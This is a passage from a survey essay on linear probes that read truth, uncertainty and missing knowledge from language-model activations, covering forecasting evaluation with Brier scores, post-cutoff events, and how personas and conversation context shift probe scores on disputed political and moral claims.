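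Probes can also detect missing knowledge directly, from the activations for a question before the model starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters a large set of trivia questions and graded the answers. They then built a difference-of-means probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly, rather than whether a statement was true.

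The resulting direction also worked on other factual questions. On questions asking which country a real city is in, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across the six models. A text classifier trained on the same trivia questions, but given only a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate model, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The difference suggests that each model's activations contain information about what it knows, beyond what the wording reveals. On the trivia questions themselves, the text classifier did slightly better in five of the six models, so wording clearly predicts a good deal too.

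This is close to the test with real but obscure towns, except that it uses questions instead of statements. The names are real, the answers exist, and the models differ in which answers they know. The most extreme cases for Mistral 7B also count against odd spelling as the main explanation. Among the questions about people's birth years that the model answered correctly, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the lowest to the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. "Jim Carter" is not an unusual spelling. The pattern fits either an unfamiliar person or weak support for the answer, because famous people are both easier to recognise and better documented. These are also only a few hand-picked examples.

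Some of the models replied "I don't know", although the prompt pushed them to answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong when they built the direction, so low scores were expected. But the questions that led to "I don't know" scored even lower than those that led to a wrong answer, so the researchers suggest that the direction measures confidence. This agrees with Lu's finding that correctness probes tend to follow a model's own judgement when that judgement is mistaken.

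One of these replies was to a question about "Victoria (Royal Family from Germany)", who was born in 1840. The name is very familiar, but the description fits more than one person. A signal that stays low for such questions would be much more useful than one that only detects unknown names. A single example can't show that the direction behaves this way.

The direction doesn't predict in general whether the model will be right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. This makes sense if the direction mainly reflects whether the model can recall a fact, because a model can recognise everything in a word problem and still miscalculate.

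### One signal of uncertainty or several

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, argue that models have no single internal signal for missing answers. They trained a separate logistic-regression probe on each of 16 datasets, covering trivia, science, everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming, to predict whether a model's answer would be wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were right 58% to 76% of the time on new questions from the same dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Most did little better than guessing on other datasets, though probes often transferred between mathematics datasets and between datasets of fact-based questions.

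Cohen and colleagues also found that most of the directions were close to perpendicular, which they take as evidence that the signals are distinct. But random error can make two probes' directions nearly perpendicular even when both probes find the same signal, which weakens this evidence. If each probe adds its own random error five times as long as the signal, then in a space with thousands of dimensions the two errors will be nearly perpendicular to each other and to the signal. The expected cosine between the two directions is then about 1/(1 + 5²), or 0.04.

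The failure to transfer is better evidence, but it depends on the measure. Cohen and colleagues report accuracy, which uses a fixed cutoff. If all the scores on a new dataset shift upwards, accuracy can fall to 50% even though the questions are still in the right order. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used AUROC, which such a shift does not affect, and trained their main direction on a much more varied set of questions. When they trained on their smaller, specialised datasets, most of the directions were close to perpendicular and transfer was unreliable. The two sets of results are therefore less contradictory than they first appear, and both suggest that factual recall and mathematics need different signals.

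Training a model to express ignorance might align these signals. Cohen and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to use a special "I don't know" token, and they report that this kind of training improves the internal signal. But in their main accuracy results, the probes were more accurate on this version than on the original for only 7 of the 16 datasets.

According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found directions in small Gemma models that reflect whether the model knows about an entity and influence whether it refuses to answer. A three-class probe could plausibly be detecting such a direction in statements about Staakess.

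A question can be unanswerable even if every name in it is familiar. Probes for unanswerability could therefore show whether a model's activations reflect missing support when everything in the text is recognisable to it. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) searched for signs of unanswerability in the hidden states of overconfident models. Heindrich and colleagues (2025) used answerability to test whether features found with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler parts, work on new data.

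### On the truth direction or apart from it

A model could represent missing knowledge separately from truth, with one number in its activations for whether the evidence favors a claim and another for how much it knows about the claim. A two-class probe would then ignore the second number. If the model instead represents only how much support a claim has, claims it knows nothing about lie at the same end of the truth direction as false ones.

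Slocum and colleagues measured implanted claims with a standard truth probe, so their results show how those claims move along the truth direction, but not whether a separate direction represents how much the model knows.

If Cohen and colleagues' directions are really perpendicular to each other, they can't all lie close to a single truth direction. For 16 perpendicular directions, the squared cosines with any other direction add up to at most 1, so if all 16 were equally aligned with the truth direction, each cosine would be at most 0.25. One or two could still be closely aligned with it, and the random errors described above make any exact estimate unreliable.

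The angle alone would also be a weak test for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction, because their probe reads a question, which has no truth value, while a truth probe reads a complete statement. Applying both directions to the same statements would be more informative. Researchers could ask a model to locate several thousand real cities, divide them into those it places correctly and those it doesn't, and write a true and a false statement about each one. If missing knowledge has its own direction, that direction should separate the two groups of cities regardless of whether the statements are true.

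The same statements would test a three-class probe trained on invented names. If the probe's third class marks missing support, it should include statements about many of the cities that the model couldn't place, even those with ordinary names, and exclude statements about Székesfehérvár if the model can place it in Hungary.

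## Events after the training cutoff and predictions about the future

News from after the training cutoff can supply statements that the invented-entity datasets lack, about familiar things but with checkable answers outside the model's knowledge. For example, training data that end in 2023 mention Donald Trump and presidential elections many times but can't contain the 2024 result. If a three-class probe put "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" in its third class, neither an unknown name nor odd spelling could explain it. Some news stories introduce people and products that are new to the model, so researchers have to select statements whose names were common before the cutoff.

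Nobody knows yet whether the claim "France will win the 2030 men's World Cup" will come true. Whether or not the prediction already has a truth value, the best score anyone can give it today is a probability. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which more information could remove, from randomness in the event itself. A model trained before the 2024 election could learn who won from a newspaper published the following week, but no document written today could tell it who will win the 2030 World Cup.

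Researchers can use an election held after a model's training cutoff to study how a probe scores predictions about undecided elections. Given the sentence "Donald Trump will win the 2024 US presidential election", a model with a 2023 cutoff computes the same activations in 2026 as it would have before the vote, but researchers can now check the answer. The sentence has to stay in the future tense, because "won" implies that the election has taken place and that somebody is reporting the result.

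### TYMES and the "uncertain" class

*Does It Know?*, a paper from a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, turned this idea into a dataset called TYMES (Temporally Measured Events). It contains true and falsified facts from several years of news articles, each with a timestamp. A researcher selects the facts dated after a model's training cutoff. The same statement can test knowledge in a newer model and ignorance in an older one, which isn't possible with Staakess.

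Comparing a model trained before an event with one trained after it would help to rule out wording as the reason a probe separates true and falsified versions of the event. If a probe separates them only in the newer model, the separation probably comes from something that model learned. Newer models are usually better in other ways too, so the comparison also needs events from before both cutoffs.

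The paper's second contribution is UCCS, an extension of contrast-consistent search that sorts statements into true, false and uncertain without labels. The original method of Burns and colleagues cannot accommodate a third class because its confidence term penalises intermediate scores. A three-way method has to penalise "uncertain" less than a weak true or false verdict but more than a strong one.

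In a simplified example of the trade-off, which is not the UCCS formula, calling a question uncertain adds a fixed penalty of 0.04 to the loss. Scores of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" have a CCS loss of 0.01, which is below the penalty, so "Yes" remains the answer. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.09, which is above the penalty, so the question counts as uncertain. The size of the penalty largely determines how many questions count as uncertain.

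*Does It Know?* reports that discarding the statements in the uncertain class improved accuracy on the rest, across a range of models and tasks. For example, suppose a probe classifies 70 of 100 statements correctly. If it sets aside 20 and would have misclassified half of them, it is correct on 60 of the remaining 80, or 75%. The improvement shows that the uncertain class contains statements the probe often gets wrong. These might be events after the cutoff, ambiguous sentences, or sentences in a format the probe classifies poorly.

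The paper calls TYMES a toy dataset and a proof of concept, which seems fair. Language models in 2023 were far weaker than current ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the UCCS experiment on newer models.

### When a later date does not mean an unknown answer

Using a dataset like TYMES requires knowing when a model's training data end, and this date is often uncertain. A developer may give only a month, and later stages of training can add newer text. If the training data include a few of the outcomes, a probe that only detects the model's memory of them will appear to forecast well. Events just before the cutoff pose the opposite problem. People go on writing about an event for months or years, so the training data may contain very little about the last few weeks they cover.

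Leaving a gap of several months on each side of the stated cutoff is therefore safer. Dai and colleagues used questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the cutoffs of all the models they tested. Researchers could also plot a probe's AUROC month by month. A sudden drop at the stated date would support that date, while a slow decline starting a year earlier would mean there is no sharp boundary.

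Some answers are easy to work out in advance. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the forecasting study with the well-calibrated probe discussed earlier, uses the OpenForesight question set, which includes a question about which stadium would host the second leg of a 2025 Champions League play-off between Rangers and Club Brugge. Each team hosts one leg, so a model that knows their home grounds has only two candidates. Brugge's Jan Breydel Stadium could therefore get a high score even if no information about the match had leaked into the training data and the model had very little ability to forecast.

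The prompt can also contain the correct answer. The main model in that study, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, usually receives retrieved news articles along with each question. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only about 30% of the time when they didn't. An article can mention the answer without reporting the outcome, as when a preview names the eventual winner. A probe trained on these prompts might therefore partly detect whether a good candidate answer appears in the text.

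A probe can also reject a falsified fact just because it is implausible. If someone changes the winner in a story about a French election to a Canadian singer, for example, the probe can reject the false version without knowing the result. The false versions therefore have to be about as plausible as the true ones. Scoring the statements with a much older model would check this, because that model shouldn't be able to tell which are true.

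### What models encode about time and possibility

A probe could respond to whether a statement is about the future, even if the model cannot predict what will happen. Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could separate past events from events after a model's training cutoff.

Models can also encode when they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, each on a different dataset. Linear probes could distinguish things learned in the first stage from things learned in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for entities the probes hadn't been trained on. This signal reflects the order of learning, not the date of an event, since a model could be trained on text about a medieval battle on the last day of training. Developers usually mix old and new text in the main stage of training, so the signal may be weaker outside an experiment with separate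 stages.

Other time-related features are easy to find. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe separated short-term choices from long-term ones with 99.2% accuracy. Accuracy was about 93% when the probe read a formatting token after the text instead of the last token of the choice. The wording of the choices may have made the task easy, so this result doesn't show that a model separates events that have happened from those that haven't.

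*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses probes on a model's activations at the end of one story event to predict whether later events involve a character's inner life, a social interaction or a change in the world. These probes forecast how a text will continue, not what will happen in the real world. A prediction about a real court case might get a high score because stories often end the way it predicts, whatever the evidence in the case.

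*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) studies the words that models choose for different degrees of certainty. It examines only the models' answers, not their activations. In one experiment, a story describes a toy hidden in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third, but if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others.

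The four larger models, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, chose the right expression 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 51% to 72% for the four smaller ones. Qwen2-7B was right 51.2% of the time but got both versions of a story right in only 2.4% of cases, so it must have given the same answer almost every time, whatever the evidence. The models were generally better at recognising when something had to be true than when it was only possible.

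In a second experiment, the models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt". The best model was right 72.8% of the time, and all of them did much better on statements of fact than on statements about what a character believed. Some of this difference may come from the future tense, because the belief statements were also predictions, such as "Ella will look for the pear in the envelope", while the factual ones described where the pear was or had been. Either way, a model's choice of words is not a reliable standard for checking whether a probe measures the model's uncertainty correctly.

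### How a time signal can move a truth score

The city and vocabulary statements used to train truth probes are all in the present tense, so the training data don't determine how a probe will respond to a signal that a statement is about the future. If that signal overlaps with the truth direction, it will raise or lower the scores of all predictions, regardless of how likely they are to come true.

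Suppose Alba and Brown are the only candidates in an election, and the model's activations support a 60% chance that Alba wins. An undistorted probe would give raw scores of about +0.4 and −0.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.6 and 0.4. If the future signal lowers every raw score by 2, the probe gives Alba 0.17 and Brown 0.08, although one of them has to win. If the model had no information about the race, both would get 0.12.

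Anyone who saw only the score of 0.17 might take it for a forecast that Alba will lose. But the two scores add up to 0.25 instead of 1, which shows that something is wrong. One correction is to subtract the average of the two raw scores, −2, from each, which gives +0.4 and −0.4 again. This works only if the signal affects both sentences equally, which is more likely for two candidates in matching sentences than for a statement and its negation.

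The shift wouldn't affect AUROC if the test contained only predictions, but it could if the test mixed predictions with settled facts, because a confident prediction could then score below a doubtful claim about the past.

Some statements about the future are as certain as statements about the past, so comparing the two can separate the effect of time from the effect of uncertainty. For example, "2024 was a leap year" and "2032 will be a leap year" both follow from the rules of the calendar. If a probe scores the first at 0.98 and the second at 0.60, the tense or the date must be affecting the score.

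### Scoring predictions against outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was reasonable. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so researchers need many predictions and a rule for scoring them. The standard rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, with perfect foresight scoring 0 and always answering 0.5 scoring 0.25.

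In this example, three of ten predictions come true. Two probes both group the ten into four more likely events, two of which happen, and six less likely ones, one of which happens. The probes differ only in the scores they give each group.

| Forecast | Score for the four likelier events | Score for the other six | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.184 |
| Extreme probe | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.273 |
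| Base rate for every event | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 for every event | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |

For the cautious probe, the four likelier events each add 0.25, whether or not they happen. Among the other six, the one that happens adds 0.8², or 0.64, and the five that don't happen each add 0.2², or 0.04. The total is 1.84, so the average over the ten events is 0.184. The extreme probe has the same AUROC, but it scores worse than a probe that always answers 0.5.

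The base rate is the share of events that happen, here 0.3. A forecast that beats it contains some information about the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison on 3,000 yes-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. It calculates a separate base rate for each part of the dataset. This matters because a probe could beat the overall base rate just by learning that one type of event happens more often than another.

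How impressive a result looks can depend on what it is compared with. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) derives forecasts from the probabilities a model assigns to output tokens. The method's Brier score was 0.186, which the paper describes as 26% better than random chance. But if a quarter of the predicted events had happened, someone who always answered 0.25 would have scored 0.188.

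### Extreme scores on real forecasting questions

Dai and colleagues' results show how much damage extreme scores can do. They tested models on 1,614 questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus. In one method, they let the model reason about a question and then compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. In the other, they asked the model to state a probability.

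For Llama-3.3-70B, the two methods ranked events almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.655. But the yes-or-no method had a Brier score of 0.265, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, while the stated probabilities scored 0.157. Dai and colleagues think the written reasoning strengthened the model's preference for one answer and pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Neither method reads activations, but a truth probe with a high gain could fail in the same way.

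Platt scaling improved the stated forecasts' Brier score to 0.139, but this may not be much better than always forecasting the base rate. The rescaled forecasts were right 83% of the time despite ranking events poorly, which suggests that most of the questions had the same answer. If 17% of the events had happened, always answering 0.17 would have scored 0.141.

Human forecasters did much better, with a Brier score of 0.061. They could read news that appeared after the models' training data ended, so forecasting skill doesn't explain the whole gap.

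Outcomes alone can't show how much evidence supports a forecast. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions over an event's true probability, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2). Both have an average of 0.6, but the second is much more spread out. Whether or not the event happens, the outcome fits both equally well, so training on outcomes gives no reason to prefer one.

To address this, they trained a small language model on the spread of human forecasts as well as on outcomes. The spread it predicted was a better guide to forecasting errors than the larger models' stated confidence. But agreement among people is only a rough substitute for the weight of evidence, because a thousand forecasters may agree because they all read the same poll.

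This small model, which has about a billion parameters, also comes close to reading forecasts from activations, because a small network attached to its second-to-last layer produces the forecast. The model normally receives a larger model's forecast along with the question. When Dai and colleagues removed that forecast, the small model's AUROC was 0.650, about the same as the 0.655 for Llama-3.3-70B's stated probabilities. But the training also changed the small model, so the result doesn't show what its activations contained beforehand.

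### Forecasts read from activations

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trains a probe without changing the forecasting model. Researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which developed the main forecasting model, did the study. The probe combines activations from many tokens to predict whether the model's own answer is correct, so it is a correctness probe rather than a truth probe.

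The probe kept some of its advantage over the model's stated confidence on news sources it hadn't been trained on. For sports questions, its calibration error was 0.064, against 0.089 for stated confidence. For questions based on Al Jazeera articles, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178.

The study also trained probes on two general-purpose models from the GLM family. The probes' calibration errors were 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for the models' stated confidence. The probes also ranked forecasts better, but some of this advantage may have come from answers or probabilities that already appeared in the models' reasoning. With those cases removed, the probes' advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the latter was too small to rule out chance.

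A probe could do well on this task by recognising easy questions. Probes that read Eternis-Forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the final probe. The model may have largely settled on its answer by then. In a larger model from the same family, answers given without reasoning matched the usual answer to 67% of questions. But the early probes could also be detecting that questions about stadiums are easier than questions about elections. Scoring several rival answers to the same question would help distinguish these explanations, because a probe that detects only difficulty would give them all the same score.

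The probe responds to evidence. The researchers removed news articles one at a time, or added a fabricated one, and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in the model's stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. The model openly accepted the fabricated article on 81% of the questions in that test. A probe that follows the model's forecast in such cases behaves more like a measure of credence than of truth.

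No published study appears to have compared the scores that an ordinary truth probe, trained on settled facts, gives to open predictions with what later happens. Researchers could test this fairly simply by recording the probe's raw scores for every possible winner of many upcoming elections and matches, changing only the name in the sentence. They could correct for gain and any time signal using events that happened after the cutoff but before the experiment began. Once the results were in, they could compare the probe's Brier score with those of the base rate and the model's stated forecasts.

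## Disputed political, moral and scientific claims

Researchers can find out what makes a truth probe's scores on disputed claims change, but they can't mark those scores right or wrong. Unlike a prediction about an election, the claim that capital punishment is unjust has no future result that will settle it.

### What a score means for each kind of dispute

The same score means something different for each of the earlier examples of a dispute, which concern evidence, values and the meaning of words.

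| Claim | Confident score | Middling score | Score that changes with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" (evidence) | The model's training favours one reading of the studies, rightly or wrongly | The studies conflict, or the model knows little about them | Reasonable if the context adds a study or specifies the size of the rise |
| "Capital punishment is unjust" (values) | The model has a moral leaning, or most of its training texts share one | The model is divided between moral views | The probe may be reading the moral view of whoever is supposed to be speaking |
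| "A hot dog is a sandwich" (meaning) | The model has settled on one definition | Usage is divided, so there is no hidden fact with a 50% chance of being true | Correct if the context supplies a definition |

A middling score could also come from a probe that works badly on the subject. Disputes often involve more than one kind of disagreement. For example, people who argue over "Abortion is murder" disagree about values and about what "murder" means.

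A probe's score can reasonably change when the context adds evidence or defines a term. A new study should change the score for the minimum-wage claim, and a tax code that defines "sandwich" should change the score for the claim that a hot dog is a sandwich. The system prompt "Respond as a conservative" gives the model no evidence about wages, so it isn't a reason for the minimum-wage score to change.

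### Truth as agreement with the majority

According to one account of how truth directions arise, they track what most texts assert. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on artificial sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With a fixed probability, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were drawn at random. A model that distinguishes correct first pairs from random ones can therefore predict the second attribute better.

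The idea is that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of annotated news articles in which about 2% of events are labeled "certainly false". Two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the label marks events that are reported as not having happened. A strike gets the label when an article correctly reports that it didn't take place.

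In the simplest version of the model, the truth direction arises in four steps:

1. The model reads the subject, "capital of France", and recalls the usual attribute by adding a vector for Paris to its activations.
2. It reads the attribute in the text and subtracts that attribute's vector.
3. If the text has "Paris", the two vectors cancel. If it has "Rome", the vector for Paris and the negative vector for Rome both remain, so the total is longer.
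4. A standard operation called layer normalisation rescales every vector to the same length. Whatever all statements have in common now takes up a larger share of the vector for a true statement than for a false one, and a linear probe can separate them.

The models memorised the attributes within about 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared after roughly 7,500 batches in training runs where 99% of the sequences were correct. It did not appear in models that learned all their parameters when every sequence was correct.

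In these steps, the "true" attribute is the one that is frequent in the training texts, whether or not it is correct. If nearly all of those texts had given Rome as the capital of France, "Rome" would count as true.

Ravfogel and colleagues drew wrong attributes at random, so no wrong answer became popular. They didn't test a dispute with two established sides, and the following calculation is an inference from their mechanism. Suppose a share *p* of the texts gives answer A and the rest give answer B. Assume also that the model retrieves the two in those proportions, as *p*·A + (1 − *p*)·B, where A and B are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Stating A subtracts A from this sum and leaves (1 − *p*)·(B − A), which has a squared length of 2(1 − *p*)². Stating B leaves a squared length of 2*p*².

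Suppose also that the vectors for all statements share a part of length 1. After normalisation, this part has length 1/√(1 + *r*), where *r* is the squared length of the rest of the vector.

| Split in the texts | Statement | Remainder (*r*) | Shared part after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | The answer all texts give | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100/0 | An answer no text gives | 2 | 0.58 |
| 80/20 | The majority's answer | 0.08 | 0.96 |
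| 80/20 | The minority's answer | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 50/50 | Either answer | 0.50 | 0.82 |

A probe trained on settled facts would put its boundary at 0.79, halfway between 1.00 and 0.58. With an 80/20 split, it would classify the majority's answer as true, almost as firmly as a settled fact, and the minority's answer as false. If the model recalled only the more common answer, the probe couldn't distinguish an 80/20 split from a settled fact.

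With a 50/50 split, both answers get the same score, which needn't be 0.5. In this example, both answers fall slightly on the true side, and a probe with a high gain could score both well above 0.5. A shorter shared part would put both on the false side. Equal scores far from 0.5 don't add up to 1, so they would be evidence for this mechanism over credence.

The calculation leaves out a matching step in which the model recalls the subject from the attribute, and a large model may work quite differently. But any mechanism that only counts assertions would treat the three kinds of dispute alike, so an 80/20 split over the meaning of "sandwich" would produce the same scores as one over the effects of a minimum wage.

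### Why a model would track who is speaking

The same theory suggests that models would represent sides as well as truth. Someone who calls capital punishment unjust is more likely than average to favour a higher minimum wage. If the first opinion in a text fully reveals the author's side, and the side fully determines the second opinion, tracking the side removes all uncertainty about the second. This reduces prediction error by 1 bit if the split is 50/50, and by 0.72 bits if it is 80/20. By comparison, tracking truth in sequences that are correct 99% of the time reduces it by at most 0.08 bits. This too is an inference, and real opinions are far less predictable, but it suggests that inferring who is writing improves prediction most on disputed subjects.

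Language models contain information about political leaning. For *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. They then trained linear probes on the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. For politicians not used in training, the best single probes' rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 with the rankings by voting record, where 1 would be a perfect match. With randomly shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15.

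The models may have memorised published ratings of these politicians, so Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to 400 news outlets without retraining. The probes' scores correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The probes also tracked changes within a single essay, scoring the case for immigration as liberal and the case against it as conservative. They track the viewpoint being expressed at that point in the text, which need not be one the model favours.

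*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe at layer 18 separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945. When asked directly, the model named the correct party only 64.4% of the time.

Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed sentences on contested issues. After "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the model described a study in which 41 million workers earned more when pushed left, and one in which the average family lost about $1,200 a year when pushed right. With the direction removed, it mentioned both higher pay and possible job losses. So a partisan signal can change what a model claims about evidence, even in a dispute that evidence could supposedly settle.

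Other examples were less clear-cut. Pushing the model either way along the direction produced objections to repealing Obamacare, and even with the direction removed, the model called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction.

A truth probe reads activations that contain this partisan signal. If the truth and partisan directions overlap, the score for a political claim will depend partly on which side the claim belongs to.

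### Probes that recover somebody's opinion

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* warns that a probe may learn a property that coincides with truth, and this warning is especially relevant to disputed claims. A claim about capital punishment can be true, widely believed or believed by the speaker without being the other two, and no label exists to show which of these properties the probe learned.

The problem is worse for CCS, which trains a probe without labels. Suppose each yes-no question in the data comes with the opinion of a character called Alice. A probe could score the answer Alice prefers at 1 and the other at 0. The two scores add up to 1 and are as far from 0.5 as possible, so the loss is zero however often Alice is wrong.

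In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any CCS probe, a probe that follows an arbitrary feature can have exactly the same loss. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models*, their experiments also showed unsupervised probes failing to find a model's knowledge when truth wasn't the most prominent feature of the text. Such probes can pick up the opinion of a person in the text instead.

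When the correct answer is known, researchers can train a supervised probe on the property they want it to detect. Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave models short stories in which the main character may be mistaken, and trained linear probes to recover both the character's belief and the actual state of affairs. Both probes were accurate, so a model can evidently represent what someone believes alongside what is true. For a disputed value judgement, researchers could label what each character thinks, but they would have no agreed correct answer on which to train the second probe.

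### How context moves a truth score

*Truth-value judgment in language models* measured how much truth scores depend on the preceding text. One test gives the model a school science question, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. It then adds premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", each marked correct or incorrect, and the probe scores one of the answers.

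The study fitted a logistic-regression probe to Llama-2-7B using questions without premises. The probe gave answers an average score of 0.50 when no premise came first, 0.78 after premises that supported the answer, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. Because the probe was trained without premises, this sensitivity to them came from how the model represents the answer in context.

The probe also responded to irrelevant text. Replacing the premises with random characters typically moved an individual score 1.04 times as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Scores could move in either direction, so the averages don't show all of this movement. Training the probe on questions with premises reduced the two figures to 0.52 and 0.58. If a disputed claim's score changes after someone adds a study to the prompt, that change alone doesn't show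 that the probe responded to the study. Researchers would need to compare it with the change caused by adding an irrelevant passage.

Longer conversations can reverse the scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-no questions. They told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. After a few examples, the probes scored the wrong answers higher than the correct ones. The scores from an ethics probe also reversed.

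These probes might only have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify the correct answer in either case. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) reversed. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side.

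Whether a language model could be conscious is disputed, but the study counts denial as the factual answer. A conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the chatbot eventually calls itself a god, also caused reversals on questions about the conversation's claims. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. This suggests that the changes depend on the role the model is playing and not just on the subject, which is also how Lampinen and colleagues interpret them. They tested few conversations, but the pattern isn't confined to weak models. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma changed most, the 12-billion one somewhat less, and the 4-billion one hardly at all.

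### Truth probes on political and moral claims

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested truth probes on contested claims. They trained the probes on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles, each paired with a slightly altered false version. One pair described *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science-fiction film in the true version and a romantic comedy in the false one. They trained a second set of probes to separate acceptable actions, such as calling in sick honestly, from unacceptable ones, such as lying about being sick. The model had no system prompt while the probes were trained.

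The researchers then applied the unchanged probes to 360 contested statements on 12 topics, including climate change and election integrity, and to 300 actions on 30 topics, including abortion and gun ownership. Each pair of items had one from each side of American politics. The researchers gave the model the items either with no system prompt or with a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

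In Llama 3.1 8B, the main logistic-regression probe gave the liberal statements a median score of 0.86 with no system prompt and 0.98 under the liberal instruction. Under the conservative instruction, the median fell well below 0.5. Conservative statements scored higher under the conservative instruction than under the liberal one, but the probe still scored many of them as false. The changes were clearest for moral claims. Across three kinds of probe, the median score for actions that conservatives accept ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 under the liberal instruction and from 0.67 to 0.97 under the conservative one.

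The probes still worked under both instructions. Their accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high, except that one kind of truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative instruction. A quirk of the training data is also unlikely to explain the shifts, because they also appeared in a kind of probe that used only hand-picked vectors for words such as "accurate" and "mistaken", with weights fitted to the statements. Most of the other seven models showed similar shifts, which appeared about halfway through their layers. In Gemma 3 4B, however, one truth probe moved significantly in the wrong direction on conservative statements.

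The conservative instruction lowered the scores of liberal claims and raised those of conservative ones, so the shifts can't come from a single signal that raises or lowers every score, like the future-tense signal described in the previous section. Subtracting an average wouldn't correct them. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the instruction rearranges the relations between concepts. With no system prompt, how "liberal" a common word was in the model's activations barely correlated with how "good" it was (0.02). The correlation was 0.75 under the liberal instruction. Under the conservative instruction, how "conservative" a word was had a correlation of 0.79 with how "good" it was.

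The default score of 0.86 is harder to interpret because the statements mix different kinds of dispute. The score could reflect a liberal bias, and the model's answers do tend to favour liberal positions. However, some politically contested claims, such as "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election", have strong evidence against them, so a probe that tracked truth perfectly would also score them low. A fair test of bias would need claims on which the evidence is divided, such as the effect of a modest rise in the minimum wage.

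The shift between instructions is easier to interpret, because an instruction to sound conservative provides no evidence about voter fraud. The probe's scores therefore can't reflect a fixed assessment of the facts. They may reflect the answer the model is about to give, since the probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, just before the reply. In line with this, the model rarely denied climate change even when told to respond as a conservative. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day instruction could help test this explanation. If a model told to respond as a conservative but reverse every answer produced liberal-looking scores, the scores would reflect the upcoming answer rather than the persona's view.

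Other parts of the prompt might matter as much as an explicit persona. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Some positions changed easily with the prompt, but no prompting technique changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. The study measured answers rather than activations, but its results are a reason to score a disputed claim in more than one language.

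### Reporting a leaning or abstaining

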